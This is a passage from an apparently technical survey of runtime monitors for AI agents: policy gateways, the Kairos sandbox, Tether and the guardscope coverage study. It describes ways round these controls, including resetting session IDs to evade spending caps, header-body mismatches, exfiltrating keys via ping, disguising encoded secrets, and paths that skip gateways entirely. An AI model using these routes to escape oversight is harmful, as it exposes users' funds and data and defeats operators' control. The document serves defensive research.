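A rule can also differ from what its author meant. In AWS's example, the stated requirement is a refund of "$500 or less", but the rule tests for an amount below 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. Amazon offers automated reasoning to find rules that are too broad or can never apply. It uses logic to check a set of rules without trying every case, but it cannot detect a mismatch between a rule and a requirement that exists only in a document or in someone's head.

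A newer service is meant to narrow this gap. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a preview in which a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures and security standards. Automated reasoning then flags conflicts, and before approving a proposed rule, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. This check should catch rules that block ordinary work. Overly permissive rules are harder to notice because the recorded calls may not include the attacks they would let through.

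### Logging before enforcing

An operator can test a rule before it affects anyone. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two settings. Each rule can be set to `ACTIVE` or `LOG_ONLY`, and the engine, as attached to a gateway, can be set to `ENFORCE` or `LOG_ONLY`. The engine's setting takes precedence, so if it is `LOG_ONLY`, the gateway doesn't act on any denial, even one from an active rule.

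The engine counts the requests whose outcome each trial rule would have changed. If a company tries a new limit of 500 euros, run 1 adds one to this count, and staff can see that the limit would block ordinary invoices. If the count stays at zero, enforcing the rule won't disrupt current traffic, but the attack it was written for may simply not have occurred during the trial.

When the engine is in log-only mode, it isn't a reference monitor, because it records forbidden payments but doesn't block them. Permission to change the mode is therefore as sensitive as permission to change the rules. A coding agent that can administer the company's cloud account might have both permissions.

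Since June 2026, rules can also use the results of Amazon's content classifiers, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced. For example, a rule can forbid a call if a classifier scores its text above 0.7 for violent content. The comparison with 0.7 is exact, but the score is a prediction, so these rules are subject to false alarms and misses, as with other classifiers. AWS recommends logging scores for days or weeks and comparing them with labelled examples before choosing a threshold.

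### What an MCP call carries

The engine can use only information that reaches the gateway. The table shows what an MCP tool call contains in the 28 July 2026 version of the protocol, and what a gateway can read from the HTTP headers (the short labelled fields before the message body).

| Information | In the call? | In a header? |
|---|---|---|
| Operation, such as calling a tool | Yes | Yes, `Mcp-Method` |
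| Name of the tool | Yes | Yes, `Mcp-Name` |
| Arguments | Yes | Only those the tool server marks |
| Name of the client software | Yes | No |
| The user's request | No | No |
| Sources of the arguments | No | No |

Before this version added the headers, a proxy had to parse the whole body to find out which tool a call was for, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal for the change. Now a simple gateway can authorize or count calls without parsing the body, although it still has to decrypt the connection because the headers are encrypted too.

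A tool server can also mark an argument to be copied into its own header. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) allows this for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, but not for the type that holds decimals. A transfer amount can therefore be copied into a header if the tool takes it as 84,050 cents, but not if it takes it as 840.50 euros. Values inside lists, such as the payees in a batch of payments, appear only in the body.

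A gateway that decides from headers is safe only if the headers match the body, because the tool acts on the body. Otherwise an agent could put 840 in the header and 8,400 in the arguments. The specification requires every server that processes the body to compare the two and reject a mismatch, but servers built for older versions don't compare them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, the official TypeScript library still opens connections with the 2025 handshake by default. For payments, it is safer for the gateway to read the body itself. AgentCore's gateway already has to do this because it passes all the arguments to the engine.

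Neither part of the message contains the user's request or shows whether the amount came from the user or from an email. Adding a field for this information would not help if the agent filled it in.

The access token is a better place, because the agent can't alter it without invalidating its signature. Amazon's identity service can add claims to a token, and AWS uses this to add an employee's department. In principle, the client boundary could have a token issued for each task, with a claim such as `approved_payee`. A Cedar rule could then permit a transfer only if `principal.getTag("approved_payee")` equals `context.input.payee`. The token for run 1 would name S, but the token for run 2 would lack the claim, so the engine would deny that payment by default. This works only if the payment agent has to present the current task's token instead of a general one of its own. Even then, the rule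 would allow repeated payments to S until the token expired.

### Rules about earlier calls

An ordinary Cedar rule checks only the current request. The July version of MCP also removed the protocol's own sessions. It has no opening handshake or session ID, so any copy of a server can handle any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool that needs to connect several calls can issue a handle, which the model passes back as an argument. Handles may be fine for a shopping basket, but injected text can influence what the model passes, so they are a poor basis for a security history.

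Amazon instead links calls with a session ID in a separate header. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that depend on a session's history, up to 24 hours back. Developers write them in Dogwood, a separate policy language that also accepts every valid Cedar rule. An example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* permits a transfer only if a balance lookup in the past hour returned the destination account. This stops the agent from paying an account number it made up. In run 2, though, the agent can look up S's account and then pay it.

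Another example rule is meant to allow only one transfer per approval. However, it treats a call to the balance tool as the approval, so a company that copied the rule unchanged would let the agent approve its own payments. The rule also counts a transfer only after it has completed, so two transfers sent at the same moment could probably both pass because neither would be in the history yet.

AWS's example rule for selling shares is a better model for payments. It permits a sale only if an approval tool returned "true" within the past hour for the same stock and number of shares. If a payment rule required the same kind of approval for the payee and amount, and only the user could make the tool return "true", the gateway would allow run 1 and refuse run 2.

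The caller chooses the session ID, so an agent can start a new session with an empty history. This defeats any rule that caps how much or how often an agent does something. The total counted towards a 3,000 euro cap returns to zero, and AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls is not a security control against a caller who picks the ID. Rules that require an earlier event, such as an approval, are harder to evade this way, because a new session contains no approvals and the engine denies the transfer.

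A company that builds its own monitor on Dogwood needs to provide, among other things, trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and a guarantee that one customer's history never reaches another customer (InfoQ, 2026). Amazon offers the published interpreter for testing the language, not for running authorization in production.

### Asking a person

AgentCore's engine can only allow or deny a call. The Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project from Microsoft, can also require a person's approval. It too sits between MCP clients and tool servers, and developers can write its rules in several languages, including Cedar. It checks each call, scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them, and inspects the tools' responses. As of April 2026 it was a preview and evaluated each call separately, so it could not detect harmful sequences of individually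 permitted calls.

In Microsoft's own test of agents that had safety rules only in their prompts, more than a quarter of 45 adversarial prompts led to a violation. The result supports putting a check outside the model, but the test didn't measure how many attacks the toolkit stops.

A tool can also ask for confirmation itself. Under the July version of MCP, a tool server can respond to a call with a question, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. The database company Supabase intends to use this to confirm queries that would delete data. A gateway between the client and the server can read the answer, but it has to rely on the client software to have gotten that answer from a person.

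The benefit of approval depends on what the approver can see. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a monitor that suspends the agent while a reviewer examines the tool's name, its full arguments and any signs of risk. In the payment example, this information is the same in both runs. A user reviewing the call can tell the runs apart by remembering what they asked for, but a compliance officer who sees only this information cannot.

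A useful approval request for a payment should therefore show:

- the exact call, including the account number as well as the payee's name;
- the user's original request, copied at the client boundary and not retold by the agent;
- where each value came from, for instance "amount: from S's email of 3 May";
- whether anyone can reverse the action.

The approval should then apply only to that exact call. Most of the second and third items must come from outside the gateway.

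People also have to read the requests, and after a long series of harmless ones they may start approving by habit, which is called approval fatigue. The evidence for this is indirect. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) reports that many coding agents now run in what Amazon calls "YOLO mode", with no human review of each action. This suggests that people find frequent requests hard to tolerate, but it doesn't show how often a tired reviewer approves an attack, which neither Microsoft nor Yuan and colleagues measured.

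AEGIS wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries that contained an "or". At that rate, if an agent made 2,000 calls a day, a reviewer would have to handle about 24 false alarms daily, while a real attack might appear only once in months. It seems better to require human approval only for actions that could do serious harm and are hard to reverse, and to let exact rules decide the rest.

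### One shared gateway or several

With one gateway for all agents, a company has one set of rules to maintain and one log to search. But an outage stops every agent, and a mistaken rule may affect all of them. If the gateway also stores credentials, an attacker who breaks into it gets access to every tool. Separate gateways limit this damage, and they can still share rules, since several of Amazon's gateways can use the same policy engine.

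Separate gateways also limit which earlier events a rule can use, because AWS requires every condition about earlier events to refer to the same gateway as the current request. If the assistant reads the inbox through one gateway and the payment agent calls `transfer` through another, no rule on the second gateway can depend on the inbox reading. A rule on a shared gateway could, as long as both calls belong to the same session and any other software between them forwards Amazon's workload token. Such a rule would still be crude, because in run 1 the assistant may also need to open S's email.

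A shared gateway has to distinguish between its agents. If they all use the same account, any permission given to the payment agent also applies to every other agent. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026) describes a new Amazon service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity. A company with one agent that handles money could reasonably compromise by giving that agent its own gateway and letting the others share one.

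### Who holds the credential

If the agent holds the bank's key, it can bypass the gateway by running a shell command that calls the bank directly, and the policy engine would not receive the call. In Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, Amazon gives the agent a placeholder instead, according to Help Net Security. The network gateway replaces the placeholder with the real key as the request leaves. An agent that prints all its settings reveals only the placeholder, and a direct call to the bank with that placeholder fails.

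This protects only actions that need the key. An agent can still delete local files or post data to a public website, so Strands Box also uses the operating system to confine the agent, at the same boundary where Kairos works. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* also argues for enforcement beyond the gateway. The comparison of placements includes measurements of what gateways cover.

A third arrangement passes the user's identity through the agent to the service behind the tool. In an example from Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026), sales and finance staff use the same agent, but the database returns only the records that the person asking may see. An injected instruction then can't reach another department's data. Amazon's engineers conclude, correctly, that no manipulation of the prompt can get past these limits, but an injection can still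 do a lot of harm within them. For example, the user in run 2 is allowed to pay S, so the bank would accept the transfer.

### Outages and delays

If the policy engine becomes unavailable, the gateway must either refuse calls or let them through unchecked. Refusing follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, but it lets anyone who can overload the engine stop the agents. For payments, refusing is usually better, because paying an invoice late does less harm than making an unauthorised transfer. An operator might let calls through for a tool that only reads public information.

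AgentCore refuses requests in some failure cases. If an engine has rules about session history, a request without a session ID fails. Changing such a rule ends the open sessions, and the next request in each one also fails. AWS also warns that if the gateway lacks a certain permission, "temporal policy enforcement fails". This could mean either that the gateway refuses calls or that it stops applying the rules. An operator should test both this case and a full outage of the engine before relying on the gateway for payments.

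Speed is a weak reason to skip the check. Over 1,000 calls, AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds longer. Yuan and colleagues compare this with the one to thirty seconds a language model typically takes to respond. They ran the gateway locally, so a remote one would add network delay. Microsoft reports less than a millisecond for its toolkit, but that figure covers only evaluating the rules. Human approval is far slower. AEGIS checks for the reviewer's answer every two seconds and waits up to five minutes.

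A gateway also has to return a response to the agent when it refuses a call. Strands Box names the rule that blocked the call, so an agent that has posted too many messages can wait instead of trying again. However, Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering* that a refusal can itself reveal information, such as the existence of a protected file, and a manipulated agent can then send that information out in a permitted message. For sensitive tools, the gateway can return a refusal without an explanation and record the reason only in the operator's log.

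## Checking effects at the edge of the agent's sandbox: Kairos

A gateway can refuse a call to `transfer`, but an agent that can run code may write a script that contacts the bank directly. A monitor can catch both routes if it checks files and network traffic at the edge of the agent's sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent and its tools run. Kairos is a monitor of this kind, built for coding agents, which routinely write and run their own programs.

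### One boundary for every route

Kairos runs the agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The monitor runs outside it, on the host computer. Three channels connect the agent to the outside:

- the file channel, which gives the agent access to the user's working directory;
- the network channel, a proxy that receives all outgoing traffic;
- the control channel, which carries the user's task in and the agent's reply out.

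A tool call, a shell command and a script all reach the monitor as file operations or network requests, so coverage doesn't depend on which interface the agent uses. The agent can be closed-source, and its vendor can update it without changing what the monitor checks.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code in which an instruction hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and pass them to `ping`, a command that tests whether another computer responds. The harness required approval for many commands that use the network, but not for `ping`. To find the address, `ping` sent the attacker's server a lookup that contained the keys. A monitor at the edge of the sandbox doesn't need a complete list of risky commands, because the lookup has to leave the sandbox whichever command sends it. Kairos redirects all outgoing traffic, which should include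 such lookups, but its evaluation did not test them.

This coverage holds only if the agent has no other channel out of the sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a sandbox no longer gives complete protection once a program inside it can reach a helper tool outside. Because the agent can't work without its model, Kairos also deliberately lets through all traffic to the model's provider, though it still decrypts and logs it. Tools that the provider runs on its own servers would therefore act outside the monitor's coverage.

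The separate kernel protects the monitor from the agent. Red Hat (2026) points out that in OpenShell, another sandbox for agents, the proxy shares a kernel with the agent, so an attacker who exploits a kernel bug could corrupt the proxy. To corrupt the monitor in Kairos, the attacker would have to break out of the virtual machine, which the design assumes nobody does.

On that assumption, and if the host and the monitor work correctly, *Kairos* gives three guarantees. Every effect that leaves the sandbox passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and nobody outside the sandbox observes a refused effect. These guarantees hold even if the agent is entirely hostile. But they cover only the monitor's control over effects, so the monitor can still release effects it should refuse.

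### Why the monitor waits

Suppose Alice asks an agent to set up a code repository, and the agent follows a guide written by Eve. The guide includes a step to install a pre-commit hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such hooks, so a monitor that refuses them will break ordinary work. But Eve's hook also sends her Alice's private key, and this becomes visible only when the hook runs.

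Kairos writes the hook to a copy of the working directory and lets the agent continue. When the agent later saves its code, the hook runs and tries to send the key. The monitor refuses that request and, based on this evidence, also discards the hook. A monitor that could only allow or deny would have had to decide about the hook as soon as the agent wrote it.

Most effects don't need this delay, because a written policy settles them. The operator, who deploys the monitor, declares which sources are trusted, which data is sensitive and what each outside party may receive. If an explicit rule forbids an effect, the monitor refuses it. Otherwise, let G be the set of values that steer the effect, such as its recipient or the command it runs, and let T be the set of values that have come from trusted sources so far. The policy releases the effect if two conditions hold:

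- every value in G also appears in T;
- the effect carries no data more sensitive than its destination may receive.

The user's task can count as a trusted source, so T includes an address the user typed but not one that appears only in an email. The text of a message doesn't have to be in T, because a summary of an email will repeat some of the email's text.

If either condition fails, the monitor defers the effect to an oracle, which can be a person, another policy engine or, by default, a separate language model with no tools. The oracle receives the user's task, the policy, the history of effects, the deferred effects and the origin of their values. For example, it may be told that the recipient came from a file called `bill.txt` and not from the user's message. The designers give the origin instead of just labelling the value "untrusted" because a model tends to treat that label as a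 verdict. The oracle can't release anything that an explicit rule forbids, and if its output is unreadable, the monitor refuses the effect.

### Staging, holding and releasing

An effect becomes irreversible when something outside the sandbox can observe it. The monitor can delay that moment for some effects, depending on what the agent needs to continue.

| Effect | Before the decision | If released | If refused |
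|---|---|---|---|
| Write or delete a file in the working directory | Applied to a copy that only the agent can see | Copied into the real directory | Discarded |
| Send a request whose answer the agent doesn't need | Held at the proxy while the agent continues with a stand-in answer | Sent | Dropped |
| Fetch content that the agent needs | The agent waits | Sent | Never sent |

Even a fetch can do harm, because an attacker can put a stolen key in the web address. In this case, the monitor can't wait for more evidence.

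The prototype sorts requests by HTTP method. It can hold requests that normally change something, such as POST, but decides whether to allow GET requests before they leave. The method is only a rough guide to whether the agent needs the real response. For example, a bank might answer a POST with a confirmation number that the next step requires, and a stand-in response couldn't supply it.

After the first deferral, later steps may build on files or answers that the monitor later discards. Kairos groups these effects and resolves them together, before anything based on a stand-in answer leaves the sandbox and by the end of the task at the latest. The prototype can keep only one group open at a time, so another effect that needs holding forces an earlier decision. In a busy session, the monitor may therefore have to decide well before the consequences are clear.

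Some other systems let an effect happen and then try to reverse it, for example by restoring a snapshot or issuing a refund. This works badly for a leaked key, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. Cordon, a runtime by Chen and colleagues, also holds effects back, but at the level of tool calls. According to *Kairos*, runtimes at that level miss effects that a script produces outside the declared tools.

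### What the agent learns after a refusal

Discarding an effect restores the files but not the agent's context, which may still contain a stand-in answer for an action that never happened. An agent whose email was discarded might still report that the recipient knows about the meeting. The monitor would have to edit the context to correct this, but a closed-source agent provides no access to it.

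Kairos therefore sends the agent a notice that lists the withheld effects, with an instruction to continue the rest of the task, which still stands. The agent may retry a refused effect only if the task explicitly requires it. The agent may not comply with the notice, and the injected instruction stays in the context, so the monitor may have to refuse the same effect more than once.

### How the evaluation went

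The designers tested Kairos on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and oracle. They ran each configuration once and compared Kairos with several other defences, including CaMeL and Progent.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
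| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

An undefended agent that follows an injection often abandons the user's task. Under Kairos, the notice after a refusal helps the agent return to the task, which probably explains part of the rise in tasks completed under attack. With Qwen3.6-35B as the agent, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 28.3 to 1.3 per cent.

CaMeL did far worse in this comparison than in its designers' tests, where it completed 77 per cent of tasks. No user was available to approve blocked actions, which puts any defence that relies on approval at a disadvantage, but the comparison does show what happens when the agent has to work alone.

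False refusals were rare. When there was no attack, the policy released 83 per cent of effects by itself, and the oracle released all but one of the rest. A strict version that refused everything the policy would have deferred stopped about as many attacks, but completed only 42.7 per cent of tasks when there was no attack. The policy provides most of the security, while waiting and the oracle make the system usable. Because the strict version removed both waiting and the oracle, this test can't show how much of the benefit comes from waiting. An oracle that decided every deferred effect immediately might have done nearly as well.

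Kairos was also tested on two harder benchmarks. One of them, AgentDyn, has 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent learns what to do as it goes. With GPT-4o as the agent, Kairos reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 37.8 per cent to 1.7 per cent. But it also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 55.5 per cent to 37.1 per cent, because later steps sometimes depended on effects that the monitor was still holding. Tasks kept 90 per cent of their success rate when they continued past one held effect, but only 62 per cent when they continued past two or more.

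In AutoDojo, a language model rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. The attacks succeeded in 8.8 per cent of cases against Kairos, 7.7 per cent against Progent and 52.4 per cent with no defence. Those that worked against Kairos used tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as authorised. CaMeL can't do such tasks, whereas Kairos attempts them and sometimes lets an injection through. An attacker who knew the oracle's inputs could probably do better, because the only feedback AutoDojo's model received was whether each attempt had succeeded.

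The monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each allowed request. Those figures exclude the oracle, whose calls increased token use by 17.7 per cent without attacks and 33.6 per cent with them. Waiting for the oracle is likely to matter much more to users than the isolation overhead.

None of these benchmarks tested the boundary itself. Their tools are simulated in memory, so they write no real files and send no requests. An adapter turned each tool call into an event for the monitor, and the policies specified which argument of each tool held the destination. The monitor would not receive this information at the real boundary. The success rates are therefore evidence for the policy and the oracle, but not that the monitor can do as well with raw files and traffic.

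### A write or a connection without its purpose

At the tool interface, a rule for `transfer` can refer to the payee because the tool defines that argument. At the edge of the sandbox, a payment is a network request, and the monitor has to identify the payee in whatever data format the bank uses. *Kairos* acknowledges that its policies can express only some of the rules available at the tool interface. The oracle has to handle the rest by inferring a request's purpose from the task and the sequence of events.

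The same difficulty affects other monitors at this level. *AgentSight* (2025) notes that tools which record system calls, a program's requests to the operating system, can't tell a harmless task from a malicious one. In an example from *AgentKernel* (2026), an agent makes the same system call to write a file whether it has a good reason or someone has poisoned its memory. AgentKernel would first check the tool call, whose purpose is easier to judge, and then restrict what the tool's process may do. This requires access to the tool interface. Kairos avoids relying on that access so that it can work with any agent.

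An encrypted connection to the bank reveals the destination but not the payee or the amount. Kairos therefore decrypts the traffic at its proxy, which presents its own certificates to programs in the sandbox. A program that accepts only the bank's real certificate will refuse to connect. The proxy also handles unencrypted passwords, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. AgentSight instead hooks into the encryption library inside the agent's environment, but each hook works only for the library it was built for. Many kernel-level monitors do neither, so their records contain no message content, as *guardscope* points out.

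Kairos tracks where a value came from by comparing text, ignoring capitalisation and spaces. If the agent rewrites a trusted value, the monitor can't match it to its source and defers the effect, which is safe but inconvenient. If the agent encodes a secret key, the monitor can't match that either, and may release the key to a destination that the policy allows. The design assumes that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise values. If it does, the three guarantees about control still hold, but the monitor may release effects that it should refuse.

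Waiting also has a limit, because harm can appear after the task has ended. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent writes a script and adds an entry for it to the system's schedule. An hour later, the scheduler runs the script, which opens a connection to the attacker. If an agent under Kairos left such a script in the working directory, the monitor would have to decide about the script before it ran, and the scheduler might run it outside the sandbox.

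Kairos also doesn't cover harm in the text of the reply. If S's email distorts the summary in run 2, Kairos passes the distorted summary on, as CaMeL does. It doesn't try to prevent attacks that only stop the agent from working, or covert channels such as signals hidden in the timing of permitted requests.

### Tether: remembering where data has been

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), also designed for agents that use a terminal, adds context by keeping a label for every file. It runs each command on a temporary copy of the files, records the command's system calls and translates them into simpler actions such as read, copy and upload. A policy engine checks these actions, and Tether either keeps the changes or discards them. A proxy holds each network request until the engine has checked the actions so far.

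Suppose an agent is allowed to upload a status report but not the company's list of servers. It could upload the report, overwrite the file with the server list, and run the same upload command again. Both uploads use the same command, file name and destination, so a check of the command alone can't distinguish them. Tether can, because overwriting the file changed its label from public to sensitive.

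Besides the label for each file, the engine keeps one for everything the agent has read, called its taint. Writing a ⊔ b for the stricter combination of two labels, the main updates are:

- read(f): taint becomes taint ⊔ label(f)
- copy(f, g): label(g) becomes label(f) ⊔ label(folder of g)

Copying a file also copies its label, so one rule against uploading sensitive files works however many copies the agent makes. A rule about past events, like those that Amazon's gateway supports, would have to describe each chain of copies separately. With three ways to copy a file, covering chains of up to four copies would take 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and a chain of five copies would still evade them. A simpler rule could block uploads of every file written after the agent first read the server list, but it would also block harmless uploads.

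The proofs are in Lean, a programming language whose proof checker verifies every step. They show, for example, that adding a permissive rule can't override a refusal and that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. Sistla and colleagues also proved that seven properties of the policy they used in their tests hold for any sequence of permitted actions. One is that data labelled "secret" never leaves the local network.

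These proofs cover only what happens after Tether has translated the system calls. If the translation misses a copy, the engine will work correctly but from a false history. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with randomly generated workflows and an agent instructed to get past the monitor. The first version missed some cases, including hard links, which give one file two names. On ten tasks in a small artificial environment, the agent's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions.

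The main evaluation replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. It compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) reviews proposed commands.

| Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 3.5% |

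The perfect score applies only to runs whose actions Tether could trace and model. The recorded runs include attacks that violate no rule about data or access, such as a malicious change to code that the agent is allowed to edit. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2 per cent of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 per cent in LinuxArena need a monitor that can judge content. Tether can't follow data through databases and background processes, though it can block them altogether. The researchers refined their shared policy on benchmark runs, so a company with different tasks would probably get more false alarms.

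Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files. Another 17 involved reading sensitive files, such as when a search command opened every file in a folder. Tether counts every opened file as read, even if the agent used nothing from it. Blocking harmless runs is the main drawback measured. The researchers also report that recording system calls slowed their experiments, but they give no figure. The prototype decrypts web traffic only for the simulated services used in the tests.

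The labels don't record what the user intended. In the payment example, reading S's email would taint the assistant in both runs. To treat the runs differently, someone would have to allow connections to the bank for the first task but not the second, much as Sistla and colleagues set the permitted hosts for each task from its description.

### The verdict on the two runs

Suppose the assistant and the payment agent run in one Kairos sandbox. The policy marks the user's request as trusted, permits payment data to go to the bank, and treats the payee and the amount as values that steer a payment. In run 1, both appear in the request, so the monitor releases the payment without consulting the oracle. If the account number comes from the invoice, the monitor defers the payment to the oracle, which will probably release it because the user asked to pay that invoice.

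In run 2, the payee and the amount come from S's email. The monitor holds the request to the bank while the agent continues with the summary. Before the task ends, the oracle receives the payment together with the user's request to summarise the inbox, and it should refuse the payment. If it does, the bank never receives the request. This result depends on the policy and on a model's judgement, which the email could influence. As with a general rule in Progent, a policy that trusts the company's list of suppliers could let the payment through if the agent has read that list and only the payee counts as a steering value.

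The sandbox's position matters just as much. If the sandbox contains only the payment agent, the control channel carries the task "Pay S 840 euros" into it in both runs. The monitor therefore trusts those values and releases both payments.

In this example, the oracle learns nothing more about what the user wanted by waiting for later events. The user's request crosses the control channel before the agent does anything, so the oracle could refuse the payment as soon as the agent attempts it. For a payment, the delay mainly leaves time to ask the user, who can serve as the oracle. Their answer would distinguish the two runs even if the sandbox contained only the payment agent.

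## Comparing the placements: which actions each one checks

Most of the tests so far measured how a monitor handled the actions it received. A monitor can do well on such a test and still be easy to bypass, because an action that never reaches it can't count as a wrong decision. Measuring coverage requires comparing the actions the monitor received with a separate record of everything the agent did. *guardscope* makes this comparison for eight designs.

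### How the experiment works

The study starts from a list of 15 kinds of path from a model's decision to an effect. They include calls to tool servers (over HTTP or a local connection), operations that code inside the harness carries out itself, programs the agent starts, direct network connections, tasks handed to another agent, and work the system runs later. The researchers drew up the list from real harnesses, and two AI models proposed and reviewed candidates. The list may not be complete.

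For each path and design, the researchers then derived one of three outcomes:

- *checked*, if the path crosses an enforcement point, whatever the verdict;
- *prevented*, if a mechanism outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocks the path;
- *bypassed*, if neither happens.

They marked a path as conditional if the outcome depends on how somebody has set up the system.

To test these derivations, they ran a fixed workload of 15 actions on each design. The number of actions matches the number of paths in the list only by coincidence. Software took the model's place and fed the actions to a real harness, so every run contained the same ones. Before each count, the software issued an action that the policy had to deny, and continued only if the monitor refused it. Otherwise, a monitor that was still starting up would look like one that misses everything.

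The researchers used Tracee, a separate sensor in the operating system's kernel, as the ground truth and checked the monitor's own log against it. If the log showed a refusal, they confirmed that Tracee had recorded no trace of the action.

### How many paths each design covers

The table counts the 15 paths by their derived outcome.

| Design | Checked | Prevented | Conditional | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
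| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with direct network traffic blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permissions and an HTTP gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

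The only calls a plain gateway always checks are HTTP calls to tool servers. Yet gateways, including Microsoft's toolkit, are the largest group of products and research systems that *guardscope* classifies. The harness's permission system checks five paths: the agent's function tools and subprocesses, and all three kinds of tool-server call. Policy engines inside the harness process, such as CaMeL and Progent, check the same five paths.

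From the kernel, a monitor could check 13 paths. It can't observe a tool whose effect stays in the harness's memory, and whether it catches scheduled work depends on the deployment. Five paths bypass every design above the kernel:

- operations that the harness's own tools carry out directly;
- traffic through a local intermediary;
- work submitted to a scheduler or another background service;
- processes that outlive the call that started them;
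- requests that a tool server sends back into the harness.

A path matters only if the agent can take it. An agent with a mailbox and a transfer tool, but no way to run code, can use few of the 15 paths. CaMeL can also use few of them, because its models can act only through a restricted program. The long lists of missed paths therefore matter mainly for coding agents and other agents that can start programs.

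The counts also give every path equal weight, so covering 13 of 15 paths doesn't mean covering 87 per cent of an agent's actions or preventing 87 per cent of the harm. For a payment agent with a single tool, the call to that tool may be the only path that matters.

### What the runs recorded

The workload contained seven tool calls, two direct network actions, and six other actions that wrote files, started processes or read credentials.

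| Design in the run | 7 tool calls | 2 network actions | 6 other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | HTTP calls checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| The same, with direct traffic blocked | HTTP calls checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
| The same, with local servers behind it | All checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
| Harness permissions, with or without a gateway | All checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
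| Policy engine inside the harness process | All checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Kernel (ActPlane) | All bypassed | 1 checked, 1 bypassed | All checked |

The harness missed even the process starts because the workload issued them as direct operations, so the permission system had no tool call to examine. The plain gateway produced identical counts on a second harness, which suggests that the result comes from the gateway's position and not from one harness's code.

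The kernel run used ActPlane, a policy engine that Zheng, Wu and colleagues present in *ActPlane* (2026). It checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and denying one, and missed the other eight, including all seven tool calls. The derivation predicts that a kernel monitor would check all 15, because it covers all four paths that the workload exercises. The kernel's score of 13 out of 15 counts paths rather than actions, so it isn't comparable with this result. *guardscope* describes its runs as confirming the derived outcomes for the kernel design as well, which seems generous.

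### Why a kernel monitor can miss a tool call

The two figures differ because the derivation considers what a monitor placed in the kernel could check, while the run tested a specific monitor, ActPlane. Any file access, process start or network message has to pass through the kernel, so a program there could in principle check it. In practice, a program checks only the events for which it has a hook, which is a point where the kernel calls it. ActPlane has hooks for events such as opening a file, starting a program and making a connection. None of the hooks deployed in the run covered the tool calls, and a documented gap let the one network action through. Zheng and colleagues promise only that ActPlane checks every event delivered to a configured hook.

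The result applies to ActPlane 0.1.8, which loaded on only one of the three kernel builds tested. A later version could add hooks, so the result shouldn't count against kernel monitors in general. But even with more hooks, ActPlane couldn't read the payee or amount of a payment, which a gateway can read in the call.

Hooks also differ in when they run. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) distinguishes security-module hooks, which run before an operation completes and can block it, from tracepoints, which run after the event. ActPlane uses the first kind to block an operation and the second to kill the process responsible. In the *guardscope* run, ActPlane loaded in tracepoint mode, and its one denial killed a new process as it started. Killing a process can prevent its later actions, but it can't recall a payment request the process has already sent. A check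 that runs after the action is too late to meet the definition of a reference monitor.

### What the counts leave open

Eleven of the 15 paths never appeared in the workload, so their outcomes, including every conditional one, come only from analysis. The analysis also assumes a single agent. The researchers argue that a company can apply a control to each agent separately. They are right about coverage, but even if both agents were perfectly covered, the payment agent's monitor could not distinguish run 2 from run 1.

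A monitor can check an action and still make the wrong decision. The runs included no adversary who tried to avoid the controls, and a single correct denial is weak evidence that a policy would stop an attack.

Coverage percentages depend heavily on who lists the paths, and they mean little without that list. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes another system, a kernel-level gateway for agents' tools, and originally claimed that it mediated 123 of 123 paths. In a rebuilt test, the gateway mediated 43 of 59 paths, and the paper now withdraws the earlier claim.

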